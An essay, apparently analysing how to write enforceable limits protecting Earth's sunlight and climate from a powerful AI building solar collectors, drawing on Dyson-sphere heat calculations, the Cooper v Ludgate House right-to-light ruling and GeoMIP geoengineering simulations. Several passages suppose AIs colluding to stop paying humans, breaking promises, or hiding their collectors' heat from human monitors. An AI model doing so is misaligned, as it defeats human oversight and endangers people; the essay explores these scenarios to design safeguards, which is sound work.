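Even a kind AI might not preserve Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. Earth intercepts about 200,000 times that much sunlight. Greenblatt says that an AI with very little concern for humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Survival therefore doesn't guarantee fields and weather, so people who want them have to ask for them explicitly.

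Other replies rely on law and self-interest. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would gain less than it spent. AIs that grow rich under existing property law might respect that law for similar reasons, since an AI that robs humans sets a precedent for robbing AIs. Others asked who would enforce the contracts, and the commenter answered that AIs would enforce them on each other. But if AIs produce everything and humans only collect an income, the AIs could gain by agreeing to stop paying, and very capable AIs would probably reach such an agreement easily. This objection is hard to answer, and the self-interest reply works best where there are many AIs that do not trust each other.

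Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Greenblatt's estimates quite cover an AI that has already promised to leave the sunlight. Yudkowsky says his argument is narrow and refutes only the step from a large solar system to a safe Earth. Greenblatt's estimates leave out AIs that gained their power through deals with humans and then largely kept to them. A promise adds a reason to leave the gap if the AI would lose something by breaking it, such as the trust of other AIs. The AI gives up so little sunlight that even a small loss from cheating can be enough to protect humans. If cheating would lose an AI a billionth of its income, it does better to give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that income and keep its word. If it would lose nothing by cheating, Yudkowsky's argument applies again in full, and humans are not protected by how little the AI would have to give up.

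### Peters's photovoltaic sphere

Collectors built outside Earth's orbit would not block any of Earth's sunlight, but the planet would be surrounded by warm collectors. Ian Marius Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, worked out what would happen if the collectors were solar cells.

The method is an energy balance. A shell warms until it gives off as much energy as it absorbs, so its distance from the Sun sets its temperature. That temperature limits the solar cells' efficiency, because they work poorly when hot. According to pv magazine, which interviewed Peters, the cells absorb part of the light, and a black layer behind them, on the outside of the shell, radiates heat away. The best cell material has a band gap (the least energy a particle of light needs to free an electron in the cell) of about 1.3 electronvolts. At one astronomical unit, Earth's average distance from the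 Sun, the shell would settle at around 400 K and convert at most 25% of the light.

Peters found that spheres inside Earth's orbit would either get too hot to work well or block too much of Earth's sunlight. Larger spheres run cooler, but they also warm Earth, and the material they need grows with the square of their distance from the Sun. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 K, which would boil the oceans.

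As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 AU, beyond Mars. It would cover 22% of the sky, generate 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts of electricity (about 4% of the Sun's power) and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. The silicon layer would be about 0.2 mm thick, similar to that in an ordinary solar panel.

A guarantee that set only a minimum of sunlight would permit the sphere that warms Earth by 140 K, because all the sunlight that now reaches Earth would still arrive.

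### A check on the heat

Anyone can check roughly how much a shell would warm Earth. Sunlight delivers 1,361 W/m² at 1 AU and weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose an opaque shell at 2.13 AU absorbs all of it and radiates the same power outward. Each square metre then emits

1,361 / 2.13² ≈ 300 W/m²

and the shell's temperature is

(300 / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ ≈ 270 K

The inner face is just as warm, so it also emits 300 W/m², towards the interior. Nearly all of that crosses the empty space inside and lands on the shell again, which leaves the shell's own balance unchanged. But Earth is in there too and receives 300 W/m² on every part of its surface, day and night. It already absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight. To shed both, it has to warm to an effective temperature of

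(540 / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ ≈ 312 K

Earth's effective temperature would be 312 K, which is 57 K above the present 255 K. The ground would be even hotter, and a warmer ocean would put more water vapour in the air, which would trap more heat.

The check assumes that the shell has no gaps, that its two faces are at the same temperature and that it absorbs all the sunlight that hits it. It also assumes that Earth absorbs all the infrared and still reflects 30% of sunlight, and that the power the cells generate ends up as heat leaving the shell's outer face. Wright argues that this last assumption holds for most uses of the energy, including computing, but not if a civilisation sends the energy away as radio beams.

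How well the inner face emits heat matters less. Wright's earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020) allows for heat from the inner surface crossing the sphere many times before the shell absorbs it. A shinier surface emits less but also reflects more of the heat that reaches it. In a closed shell at one temperature these effects cancel, so Earth receives the same 300 W/m².

Peters's figure of 140 K probably differs mainly because of the shell's distance from the Sun. For a shell at 1 AU, the formula gives 394 K, close to Peters's 400 K, so the two calculations agree on the shell's temperature. Moving the shell in from 2.13 AU to 1.1 AU raises the extra heat to about 1,125 W/m² and the warming to 139 K. The 140 K figure therefore looks like the result for a sphere only a little larger than Earth's orbit. Sunlight reflected by the cells would add some warming that this check doesn't include.

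For the partial sphere, the check is too pessimistic. With 22% coverage, most of the heat from the inner faces escapes through the gaps. If both faces emit equally well, each gives off about 170 W/m², and Earth absorbs an extra 37 W/m² and warms by about 9 K. But in an open swarm, the warming depends on how well the inner face emits. If it emits only a fifth as well as the black outer face, the warming falls to just under 3 K, which agrees with Peters. The black outer layer in Peters's design would direct heat outward in this way, which is a likely explanation for the match.

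The same arithmetic applies to a swarm of collectors close to the Sun. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noticed that leaving a gap in the swarm would not be enough, because Earth would get its sunlight through the gap plus a similar amount of infrared from the surrounding collectors. The figures below are averages over Earth's whole surface.

| Collectors | Sunlight Earth absorbs (W/m²) | Added infrared (W/m²) | Effective temperature |
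|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 0 | 255 K |
| Full swarm at Mercury's distance, no gap | 0 | 340 | 278 K |
| Full swarm at Mercury's distance, gap for Earth | 240 | 340 | 318 K |
| Full shell at 1.1 AU | 240 | 1,125 | 394 K |
| Full shell at 2.13 AU | 240 | 300 | 312 K |
| 22% swarm at 2.13 AU, both faces black | 240 | 37 | 264 K |

If the swarm had no gap, Earth would be completely dark. It would still receive as much total power as it does now, and it would absorb more of that power because clouds and ice reflect less infrared than sunlight. The swarm would fully comply with a minimum set for total power, so the minimum has to apply to visible light, and a separate maximum has to apply to infrared.

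That maximum can be tight, because Earth now receives almost no heat from space except from the Sun. Holding the warming to 0.1 K would mean limiting the extra infrared to about 0.4 W/m². Black collectors at 2.13 AU could then cover only a quarter of one percent of the sky. A swarm at Mercury's distance that radiated evenly in all directions could use only about a thousandth of the Sun's output. The maximum of heat could therefore restrict the bound party far more than the minimum of light, unless it insulates the faces turned towards Earth or points its radiators away from the plane of Earth's orbit. The commenter suggested directing the infrared away or shielding Earth from it, and thought neither would be much of a burden for a superintelligence. Insulating the Earth-facing side seems easy for an open swarm, but a closed shell around Earth's orbit could keep its heat off Earth only by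 sending it outward as something other than heat from a warm surface, or by running much colder than its distance allows.

Peters proposes to counter the warming with a system for controlling Earth's temperature. The drawback, as with the lamps, is that somebody has to maintain the shade or reflector that keeps the planet habitable. A guarantee that relied on it would need a named maintainer.

### A limit breached when the swarm is nearly finished

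All of these structures are finished, but a real swarm would grow, probably exponentially, because each new collector supplies power for making more. *Eternity in six hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) gives a schedule for such growth. Machines mine Mercury, launch collectors into orbit around the Sun and use the power to mine faster. They take the planet apart in 31 years, and most of the material leaves in the last four. If the swarm left no gap for Earth, sunlight here would hardly change for 27 years. It would be down a few percent by the end of the 28th, and nearly all the remaining sunlight would be lost in the last three years.

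The lateness follows from the growth. If the swarm doubles in area every τ years, and the guarantee counts a breach once Earth has lost a fraction q of its sunlight, the time left between the breach and full coverage is

t = τ log₂(1/q)

If the swarm doubles every six months, which roughly reproduces the schedule above, it breaches a 10% limit 20 months before the end. A 1% limit gives 40 months and a 0.1% limit five years. Each tenfold tightening adds only 20 months, however good the instruments are. Because sunlight naturally varies by around 0.1% over the Sun's eleven-year cycle, a much lower limit would be hard to check by measuring sunlight alone. If the swarm doubled every month, a 1% limit would give less than seven months.

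Time is one problem, and the swarm's power is another. When a swarm has taken 1% of Earth's sunlight, it is collecting about 1% of the Sun's output, roughly 200 billion times the power that humanity uses. By the time humans detected the breach, they could no longer hope to resist the party responsible.

A limit on measured sunlight is nearly worthless as an alarm for humans, but it still has some use. A party bound by the limit and intending to comply would know exactly what to design for, and would plan the gap in its collectors long before the sunlight changed. The limit could also matter to other AIs, if they had agreed to punish a breach and were still strong enough to do so.

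At Trail, the recorder on the Canadian side triggered emission cuts, so the smelter had to act before the gas reached American farms. The equivalent for a swarm of solar collectors is to limit the collectors, wherever they are, even before they shade Earth.

The collectors' heat would be detectable much sooner than their shadow. A loss of one part in a million of sunlight is invisible against the Sun's glare, but warm collectors stand out in infrared against a cold sky. Dust between the planets already absorbs very roughly one ten-millionth of the Sun's light and glows faintly. A swarm would exceed a limit set at about that level 23 doublings before full coverage, or nearly twelve years before if it doubles every six months. A party bound by the limit could hide some of the glow by pointing its radiators away from Earth, so humans would want instruments in more than one place.

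Even this warning comes late in terms of power, since one ten-millionth of the Sun's output is still about two million times what humanity uses. To catch a swarm while it is small by human standards, the terms would have to cover the first factories able to build more factories, or the first shipments of material off Mercury. Such terms closely resemble a border, and a rule such as "no self-copying industry on Mercury" would ban a lot of harmless activity, so the party bound by it may want much more in exchange.

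A less demanding approach is a series of checkpoints. The bound party would have to announce its plans before building anything, then stop at each tenfold increase in collecting area until humans had measured the light and heat reaching Earth and compared them with the plans' predictions. A party willing to break the final limit could ignore the checkpoints too, but they would help catch an honest party's mistakes, such as forgetting that a gap that lets sunlight through doesn't reduce the infrared reaching Earth. At a thousandth of full coverage, that mistake warms Earth by about 0.1 K, and the builder can still fix it by turning some radiators.

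The terms should also cover broken collectors. The gap stays open only while each collector keeps moving or turning out of Earth's light, and a broken one will drift through it from time to time. If maintenance stops, Earth slowly goes dark even though no one decided to break the promise. The bound party would therefore need a separate duty to clear away broken collectors for as long as the swarm exists.

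## The English right to light: enforcing a minimum

English courts have dealt with disputes over blocked daylight for about two hundred years, because a tower built entirely on its own plot can still darken the flat across the road. Some owners have a right to light, under which neighbours may reduce their daylight to a minimum level but not below it. The most thorough recent test of the right is the High Court's *Kevin Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* (2025), in which Mr Justice Fancourt heard nine days of argument about two London flats.

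### Twenty years at a window

An owner usually acquires the right by receiving daylight through a window across a neighbour's land for 20 years without a break. The right covers only the parts of the neighbour's airspace that the light crossed throughout those years. If the neighbour demolished an old warehouse last spring, the window's owner has no right to the extra light, and the neighbour can replace the warehouse with another of the same size.

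The owner of a window that has had light for 20 years acquires a right only to enough light for comfortable use of a home or business "according to the ordinary notions of mankind", as the House of Lords held in *Colls v Home and Colonial Stores* (1904). The test is whether the remaining light is enough, and the amount the builder took does not matter in itself. A builder may therefore take most of the light from a very bright room and owe nothing, while a smaller loss in a dim room can be unlawful. Fancourt traced the rule to the public interest in letting cities develop.

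### Half the room at table height

Nobody can calculate the ordinary notions of mankind. In the 1920s the surveyor Percy Waldram devised a substitute that the whole industry still uses:

1. Draw a plan of the room at a height of 85 cm, roughly that of a table.
2. At points across the plan, work out how much sky is visible through the window, as a share of the whole unobstructed sky. Surveyors give more weight to sky whose light falls steeply on the table.
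3. Draw a line through the points where the share is 0.2%. Waldram called this the "grumble line", because people sitting beyond it would tend to complain.
4. Measure how much of the room lies on the window side of the line. If it is at least half, the room has enough light.

The 0.2% comes from Waldram's estimate that ordinary tasks need one lumen per square foot, or about 10.8 lux. Under an evenly grey sky giving 5,400 lux outdoors, a patch making up 0.2% of the sky would supply that much.

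Take an invented bedroom 4 m deep and 3 m wide, with a central window 2 m wide whose top is h = 1.5 m above table height. A long building stands D = 20 m away and rises H = 10 m above table height. Someone who backs away from the window with one eye at table height loses the sky when the top of the window lines up with the roof opposite. By similar triangles, this happens at a depth of

x = hD / (H − h) = (1.5 × 20) / 8.5 ≈ 3.5 m

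The grumble line is slightly closer to the window, at about 3.2 m, because the last sliver of visible sky provides less than the required 0.2%. About 80% of the room passes.

Now the neighbour replaces the building with one that rises 20 m above table height. The sky disappears from view at 1.6 m, and the grumble line is just short of that. Only about 40% of the room is well lit, so the new building infringes the right. A building rising 16 m above table height would have put the line at 2 m and left exactly half the room well lit. The neighbour could therefore have added six metres and taken more than a third of the well-lit area without owing anything.

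### A finished tower becomes a nuisance

Arbor is a 19-storey office building near Blackfriars Bridge, the first of eight large buildings planned for the Bankside Yards site. Kevin Cooper owns a seventh-floor flat nearby, and Stephen and Jennifer Powell own one on the sixth floor. They asked the court to order the developer to cut Arbor back. But neither flat was short of light at the time of the trial, because the developer had demolished a large building in front of them in 2019 and not yet replaced it.

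The dispute arose because the developer gained legal protection for the rest of the scheme after most of Arbor was up. In January 2022 the local council agreed to use a planning power, section 203 of the Housing and Planning Act 2016. The land passed to the council and back again, and from May 2022 the developer could put up the remaining buildings even if they infringed rights to light. The flat owners could claim only for the fall in their flats' value. Arbor was already standing and got no such protection. The owners had not needed to fight Arbor while they could still have stopped the later towers, but now it was the only building they could fight.

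The two towers planned closest to the flats would have 32 and 30 storeys. The two sides disagreed about whether the light that still crosses that part of the site belonged in the baseline. The developer wanted to count it because it was there and the owners still had a right to it, even if they could no longer enforce it with an order to stop building. The owners wanted to leave it out because they had no way to keep it.

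The Powells conceded that they had no case on the developer's baseline, and Fancourt found that Cooper would have lost on it too. On the owners' baseline, three rooms fell well below the minimum.

Fancourt did not find the question easy, but he chose the owners' baseline. The older cases depended on whether the light would last, not on who had a right to it. In a 1933 case, judges counted light from skylights that an owner had removed from his own building, because he could be sure of keeping that light. Fancourt also considered what would have happened if the protected towers had gone up first. Everyone would then have measured Arbor's effect against the remaining light, and he saw little reason why the order of construction should change the answer. Owners also risked losing their claim under the statute if they let a year pass after losing the light.

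The developer objected that the owners would be paid twice for the same loss of light. Fancourt answered that the court would compensate them for the light lost to Arbor, and the council scheme for the light lost to the other towers.

The developer also called it unprecedented to allege a serious infringement while the later towers were unbuilt and the flats were still bright, which they might stay for five to ten years. Fancourt answered that the developer's own baseline also left out light the flats were receiving, because it excluded the extra light let in by the demolitions. He thought it very likely that the towers would be built.

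The choice of baseline can therefore decide a case before any measurement, and the drafters of a guarantee to humans would have to choose one too. If several AI systems build collectors, each could argue that Earth still has plenty of sunlight by counting what the others have not yet taken. Under Fancourt's rule, only sunlight that humans can be sure of keeping would count. A 1932 case is an even closer parallel. A house in Sheffield had windows facing north and east, and the judge held that the neighbour to the north could not build as high as it liked by relying on light that the neighbour to the east might one day block. Fancourt did not apply the 1932 rule to Bankside Yards, because one company ultimately owned the whole site.

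### Visible sky or predicted light

The developer's expert, Gordon Ingram, argued that Waldram's method was out of date. It assumes an evenly bright sky and ignores direct sun, the direction a room faces and light reflected off its walls. Ingram preferred a computer model that uses local weather records to predict the light at points across a room for every daylight hour of the year. The result, median daylight illuminance, is the level that half the points reach for half of those hours. A British standard for new homes sets targets of 100 lux for a bedroom, 150 for a living room and 200 for a kitchen.

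The results below use the owners' baseline and compare the rooms without and with Arbor. The Waldram figures are the percentage of the room that is well lit.

| Room | Waldram, owners' expert | Waldram, developer's expert | Median daylight, developer's expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powells' main bedroom | 53.5 → 33.7 | 55.9 → 35.3 | 149 → 97 lux |
| Powells' living room and kitchen | 54.5 → 37.8 | 56.1 → 40.3 | Below target as one room |
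| Cooper's main bedroom | 38.3 → 28.9 | 47.8 → 35.4 | 125 → 95 lux |

In Ingram's own model, all three rooms fell below the target. He still concluded that they had enough light, relying largely on coloured maps of the rooms that he said an expert could read. Fancourt was unconvinced, and thought this would replace an agreed standard with one surveyor's opinion.

He also doubted that the new targets measured what the law protects. The European standard sets a target of 300 lux over half the room and 100 lux over 95% of it, but the British version sets only 100 lux over half. Surveyors also leave out a 30 cm border around the walls, so in a room three metres square the British target has to be met over only 32% of the floor. Waldram's method had been in use for a century, and Ingram's own firm had used it to make settlement offers to the neighbours. The method has known errors in both directions.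 It makes a room seem darker than it is by ignoring reflected light, and brighter by ignoring window frames.

The judgment only partly supports preferring a crude measure that both sides can compute to a better one they dispute. Every method supported the same conclusion, so Fancourt never had to choose between them, and he said he would consult the newer models in a marginal case. The experts also disagreed when they applied the crude measure. On the developer's baseline, Ingram found 52% of Cooper's bedroom well lit and the owners' expert found 43.5%, which put them on opposite sides of the threshold. They differed because Ingram had left out a built-in wardrobe and the space around the door. Fancourt preferred the lower figure. But the computer model gave the same room 195 lux, nearly twice its target, and he concluded that the light was probably insufficient but that this did not substantially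 harm the use of the flat as a whole.

Still, the experts had more to disagree about when they used the newer model. With Arbor in place, their estimates for Cooper's bedroom were 95 and 52 lux, partly because they chose different areas to measure and different values for how much light the terrace reflects. Anyone setting a flux budget would need to fix such inputs in advance, however simple the formula. Another advantage of basing a guarantee on visible sky is that nobody can meet it with lamps.

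### Money in place of daylight

The usual remedy for a continuing nuisance is an order to stop it, and a defendant who would rather pay has to persuade the judge. Arbor's developer did. Protecting the flats might have meant demolishing Arbor down to the tenth floor. Demolition would have cost £15–20 million and rebuilding about £225 million, while similar flats nearby cost perhaps £2 million each. The order would probably also have been futile, because the developer could have obtained permission for an equally large building, this time with section 203 protection. Arbor's tenants had not had a chance to object, and Fancourt gave weight to the public benefit of a modern office building. He refused the order even though he accepted that the owners wanted their light and not just money.

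To set the damages, Fancourt imagined a reasonable negotiation in August 2019, just before construction began above ground. Building Arbor at full height was worth roughly £30 million more to the developer than a version that respected the flats' light. He thought the developer would have offered 12.5% of that gain, or £3.75 million, to everyone who could object. A third of the offer, £1.25 million, would go to the two flats, with £725,000 for the Powells and £525,000 for Cooper. These sums seemed high for flats worth around £1 million each, so he reduced them.

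| | Powells | Cooper |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's first offer | £36,000 | £23,000 |
| Fall in the flat's market value | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Sum claimed, at least | £3 million | £3.37 million |
| Award | £500,000 | £350,000 |

*Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited*, from the owners' barristers at Maitland Chambers, describes the awards as probably the highest of their kind in a right-to-light case.

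Fancourt thought his ruling on the baseline might be appealed, but the 2026 accounts of the case report only a March 2026 ruling on legal costs. According to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Costs, Conduct & Counter-Offers*, the developer argued that it had won because Arbor was still standing. Fancourt disagreed and awarded the Powells two-thirds of their costs. Cooper got only a third, because he had answered an offer of £500,000 by asking for £7 million. Solicitors Journal's *Cooper v Ludgate House* explains that Cooper avoided a worse result because the offer also required him to give up other rights, whose value nobody had established.

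If the remedy for breaching a minimum doesn't restore the light, developers can pay to breach it. In this case the developer paid £850,000, less than 3% of what the extra height was worth, and the flats will still lose their light. Fancourt did limit such purchases. He said the waste of demolition would not automatically excuse a developer, and one who had acted cynically could expect little sympathy. He also said that if the law had allowed damages only for the fall in market value, the owners would have had a strong argument for cutting Arbor back.

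Courts do sometimes favour restoring the light. In *Beaumont v Florala*, a 2020 dispute between two London businesses, the judge found the owner entitled to an order protecting its light, with £350,000 as the alternative. Estates Gazette reported that the Court of Appeal declined to hear the developer's challenge. But the law firm Clarke Willmott points out that if the neighbour mainly wants money, such an order just strengthens its bargaining position. A developer can then still pay to go below the minimum, although the neighbour has more say over the price.

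Weighing the costs of removal after a structure is built is a problem for a guarantee to humans, because the argument against removal gets stronger as the structure gets bigger. Dismantling a half-built swarm of solar collectors would be far more wasteful than dismantling Arbor. Fancourt noted that a request to stop Arbor before construction would have required a very different evaluation, which is a good reason to check a builder's plans first and to write the duty to restore sunlight into the guarantee. Fancourt could also take comfort that the owners could sell their flats and buy well-lit ones nearby.

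## A climate experiment: the same energy balance, a different climate

The surveyors in the Arbor case argued about how to reduce the daylight in a room to one number. For a planet, the obvious number is the energy balance, which is the sunlight Earth absorbs minus the infrared it emits to space. A guarantee could require the bound party to keep this balance at zero by any means it chooses.

An experiment on solar geoengineering, the idea of reflecting sunlight to counteract global warming, happens to test this rule. The experiment, called G1, is the simplest in the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), in which research groups run the same simulation on their own climate models and compare the results.

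### Four times the carbon dioxide and a dimmer Sun

Each group starts from a stable simulated preindustrial climate, then quadruples carbon dioxide, from about 285 to about 1,140 parts per million, and dims the Sun at the same time. It adjusts the dimming until the energy balance over the first ten years is within 0.1 W/m² of its preindustrial value, then runs the simulation for 50 years. The designers chose two very large, opposing changes, which nobody proposes making to the real Earth, so that the effects would stand out from the weather.

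The groups make a first guess at the dimming with a simple formula. If the extra carbon dioxide traps F watts per square metre and the planet reflects a fraction α of its sunlight, then sunlight has to fall by

ΔS = 4F / (1 − α)

The 4 is the ratio of Earth's surface area to the area of its sunlit disc. With F = 7.4 W/m² and α = 0.3, sunlight would have to fall by 42 W/m², or 3.1%.

Offsetting carbon dioxide takes more dimming in climate models than the formula predicts. Russotto and Ackerman (2018), in *Changes in clouds and thermodynamics under solar geoengineering*, report dimming of 3.2% to 5.0% across 11 models. One reason is that low cloud thins in every model, partly because plants release less water when carbon dioxide is plentiful. Thinner cloud reflects less sunlight, so the Sun has to dim further. The highest figure is more than one and a half times the lowest, so two honest parties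 could disagree widely about how much dimming offsets a given amount of carbon dioxide.

### What the balanced planet looks like

The table shows changes from the preindustrial climate. The global and land figures come from the four models in *Solar irradiance reduction to counteract radiative forcing from a quadrupling of CO2* (Schmidt, Alterskjær and colleagues, 2012). The Arctic and plant figures come from *Climate model response from the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)* (Kravitz, Caldeira and colleagues, 2013), which compared 12 models, including 8 with plant growth data.

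| | Carbon dioxide alone | Carbon dioxide and a dimmer Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | +5.5 K | +0.1 K |
| Land temperature | +7.5 K | +0.4 K |
| Arctic temperature | +10.5 K | +1.0 K |
| Global rain and snow | +8.8% | −4.7% |
| Rain and snow on land | +8.3% | −6.3% |
| Plant growth on land, billion tonnes of carbon a year | +49 | +51 |

Dimming the Sun removes nearly all the warming and prevents 97% of the loss of Arctic sea ice. But the tropics end up about 0.3 K cooler than before and the polar regions about 0.8 K warmer. Carbon dioxide alone increases rainfall, but adding the dimming reduces it below its original level. Large parts of eastern North America and northern Eurasia lose 10 to 20% of their rain and snow, with the biggest losses in summer, and parts of the Amazon lose more than 20%.

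It is less clear whether the land would be drier, because evaporation falls about as much as rainfall, and the difference between them hardly changes over most of the world. Schmidt and colleagues compared how much heat the ground loses by warming the air, as dry ground mostly does, with how much it loses by evaporating water. By that measure, the regions that lost rain did get drier.

A breach would be hard to prove from rainfall records. Kravitz and colleagues found that, outside the big deserts, the change in annual rainfall was within natural variability over 96% of the globe. A farmer who lost a tenth of the summer rain would have trouble showing that it was not just a dry year.

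Plant growth rises by an average of about 120%. Nearly all of the increase comes from carbon dioxide, which acts as a fertiliser. The dimming adds only about 2 billion tonnes of carbon a year, largely by sparing plants from heat. The models' estimates of the total increase range from 4 to 121 billion tonnes. Even if the average is right, a planet whose vegetation grows twice as fast is not in its original condition. Like the nitrogen that European governments limit, the extra carbon dioxide could let some plants crowd out others. It also acidifies the ocean, which dimming does not prevent.

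### Why matching the total is not enough

Dimming the Sun by a fixed percentage removes the most energy where there is the most sunlight, so the tropics lose more than 10 W/m² and the polar regions less than 2. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and traps heat more evenly. Together, the dimming and the carbon dioxide leave the tropics with a deficit of 1.5 W/m² and the poles with a surplus of 2.4.

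The effects of dimming sunlight and adding carbon dioxide also differ by season. In the polar winter there is no sunlight to dim, but carbon dioxide still traps heat, so the remaining polar warming is greatest then. Dimming alone could not meet a rule that required the energy balance to stay the same at every latitude in every season.

Rainfall depends on the height at which the energy arrives. Air constantly loses heat by radiating infrared, and water vapour replaces most of that heat when it condenses into rain. Extra carbon dioxide slows this heat loss, so less condensation is needed to balance it. Dimming the Sun does little to speed the loss up again, because most sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground.

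Seeley, Lutsko and Keith (2020), in *Designing a radiative antidote to CO2*, put numbers on this with a detailed model of a patch of atmosphere about 100 km across. If temperature stays fixed, the change in rainfall is

ΔP = k F (c − s)

where k is a constant and F is the energy that carbon dioxide traps and the dimming removes. The other two terms are the shares of each change that act at the surface, c for carbon dioxide and s for sunlight. In their model, quadrupling carbon dioxide trapped 9.7 W/m², of which 4.6 acted at the surface, so c is about 0.5. Dimming the Sun by 3.75% cancelled the 9.7, but about three-quarters of the missing sunlight would have reached the surface, so s is about 0.76. The air was left with a surplus of 2.7 W/m² and the surface with a similar deficit.

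Rain in the model releases about 92 W/m² of heat, so a surplus of 2.7 W/m² should reduce rainfall by about 3%. In the simulation, rainfall fell by 2.2%. Dimming the Sun less would restore the rain but warm the planet. All 12 models that Kravitz and colleagues compared show this trade-off.

### Newer models and newer experiments

Climate models have changed a lot since these studies, and the latest generation tends to warm more for a given amount of carbon dioxide, but this made almost no difference to the G1 results. In *Comparing different generations of idealized solar geoengineering simulations*, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues compared 13 older models with 7 newer ones and found an average dimming of 4.14% in both groups. The changes in temperature and rainfall were statistically indistinguishable. The main differences were in clouds and in plant growth, which increased by an average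 of 51 billion tonnes of carbon a year in the older models and 38 billion in the newer ones. The agreement is good evidence that the pattern comes from basic physics, although the models share some code and assumptions, and nobody can check them against a real planet with a dimmed Sun.

Researchers are still running the experiment. Cui, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *CAS-ESM2.0 Dataset for the G1ext Experiment of the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project*, ran an extended version on a model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the project now focuses mainly on more realistic plans. Visioni, Robock and colleagues (2026), in *The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP) contribution to CMIP7*, describe a new set of simulations that start in 2035, assume moderate emissions and are designed to hold warming at 1.5°C. Most use reflective particles. An optional one, G7-1.5K-Shade,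 dims the Sun uniformly, partly to study sunshades in space, and will be closer than G1 to anything a builder in space might do.

The new protocol also bears on how many latitude terms a limit would need. Its designers track three temperatures: the global average, the difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between equator and poles. Each is an average over the globe with a different weight at latitude ψ:

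w₀ = 1, w₁ = sin ψ, w₂ = ½(3 sin²ψ − 1)

The main particle experiment controls only the global average, for simplicity. In an earlier version, most models kept the other two steady as well, but an American model overcooled the Northern Hemisphere, and a British and a Japanese model left the Arctic too warm. Visioni and colleagues expect that the best way to place the particles will differ from model to model.

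The same weights can be applied to the energy balance. In G1 the global average differs from its preindustrial value by 0.05 W/m². A rough calculation from the surplus at the poles and the deficit in the tropics puts the equator-to-pole term at about 0.5 W/m², ten times the difference in the global average. Adding this one number is therefore enough to show most of the variation with latitude that the global average misses, though not the loss of rain.

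### The same watts in different colours

G1 dims every wavelength equally, but a bound party that filtered sunlight or added to it could also change the mix of wavelengths. These are approximate figures for the 1,361 W/m² that reaches the top of the atmosphere.

| Band | Wavelength (nm) | Power (W/m²) | Share | Effects on life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UV-C and shorter | Below 280 | 7 | 0.5% | Lethal to cells, but the air absorbs it; part of it creates ozone |
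| UV-B | 280–315 | 17 | 1.2% | Burns skin, damages DNA and crops; lets skin make vitamin D |
| UV-A | 315–400 | 86 | 6% | Ages skin |
| Visible | 400–700 | 532 | 39% | Powers photosynthesis and sight |
| Infrared | Above 700 | 719 | 53% | Mostly heat |

Suppose the bound party removes 17 W/m² of infrared and adds 17 W/m² of UV-B, with the same mix of wavelengths as natural UV-B. The total is still 1,361 W/m². Infrared has fallen by 2.4%, which nobody would feel, but UV-B has doubled. If the ozone layer stayed the same, twice as much UV-B would reach the ground. Since UV-B causes most sunburn, someone who now burns in 20 minutes would burn in little more than 10.

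If infrared replaced a fifth of the visible light, the total energy would again be unchanged, but this different swap would harm crops. Greenhouse growers estimate that 1% less light reduces the harvest by up to 1%, so yields might fall by as much as a fifth. People might not notice the dimmer days, because their eyes would adjust.

A limit on temperature would not prevent this, because infrared keeps an icy planet warmer than visible light does. Ice and snow reflect most visible light but absorb much more of the infrared, and so do water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air. *The Effect of Host Star Spectral Energy Distribution and Ice-Albedo Feedback* (Shields, Meadows and colleagues, 2013) simulated ocean-covered planets under different stars, including two that received 90% of the power that Earth receives. Under the Sun's spectrum, the planet froze over completely, averaging 215 K. Under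 the spectrum of a red dwarf, a small cool star that emits about 95% of its power as infrared, it averaged 288 K, about the same as Earth today.

The simulated oceans carried no heat towards the poles, so these planets freeze more easily than the real Earth. Still, the warm planet received only about a tenth as much visible and ultraviolet light as Earth does. Under a similar spectrum, a party bound by the limits could keep Earth at its present temperature and still starve most of its plants.

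### How many limits would be enough?

The easiest improvement is to forbid offsetting one change with another. If sunlight has its own floor and carbon dioxide its own cap, G1 would violate both, and nobody would need to establish its effect on regional climates, such as rainfall in Siberia. A single limit on the energy balance is attractive because it gives the bound party more freedom, but that freedom also allows the tropics to cool and rainfall to decline.

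The spectrum probably needs limits on at least the five bands in the table, plus a ceiling on the longer infrared that warm solar collectors emit. Most bands need a floor as well as a ceiling. Almost no UV-C reaches the ground, but it still needs a floor because its shortest wavelengths create the ozone that blocks UV-B. If a party filtered out UV-C to protect humans, more UV-B could reach the ground and cause sunburn.

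Finer bands would close more loopholes. Photosynthesis depends on the number of photons, and a watt of red light at 700 nm carries 1.75 times as many as a watt of violet light at 400 nm. Many plants also compare red light with the infrared just beyond it to tell whether a neighbour is shading them. Alternatively, the limits could weight each wavelength by the harm it does, as the UV index does for sunburn. But weights based on human skin would not protect wheat or plankton, so several indexes would be needed, and each could be disputed.

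Six bands, three latitude terms and four seasons would make 72 limits. Humans would need a baseline and a calibrated instrument for each band, and would also have to allow for natural changes, since the Sun's shortest ultraviolet varies far more than its total output. If each limit had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, and the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52%

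A bound party that faced a false accusation every other year would have a good excuse to ignore real ones.

Most of those limits are unnecessary for incoming sunlight, because Earth's orbit, its tilt and the Sun's brightness determine how much reaches each latitude in each season. If the orbit and tilt stay the same, drafters can limit each band once and require any shade to fall evenly across the sunlit side of Earth throughout the year. Separate terms for latitude and season are needed mainly if the guarantee limits the energy balance, which also depends on clouds, ice and outgoing heat. This is a strong reason to limit incoming sunlight and leave the climate out of the formula.

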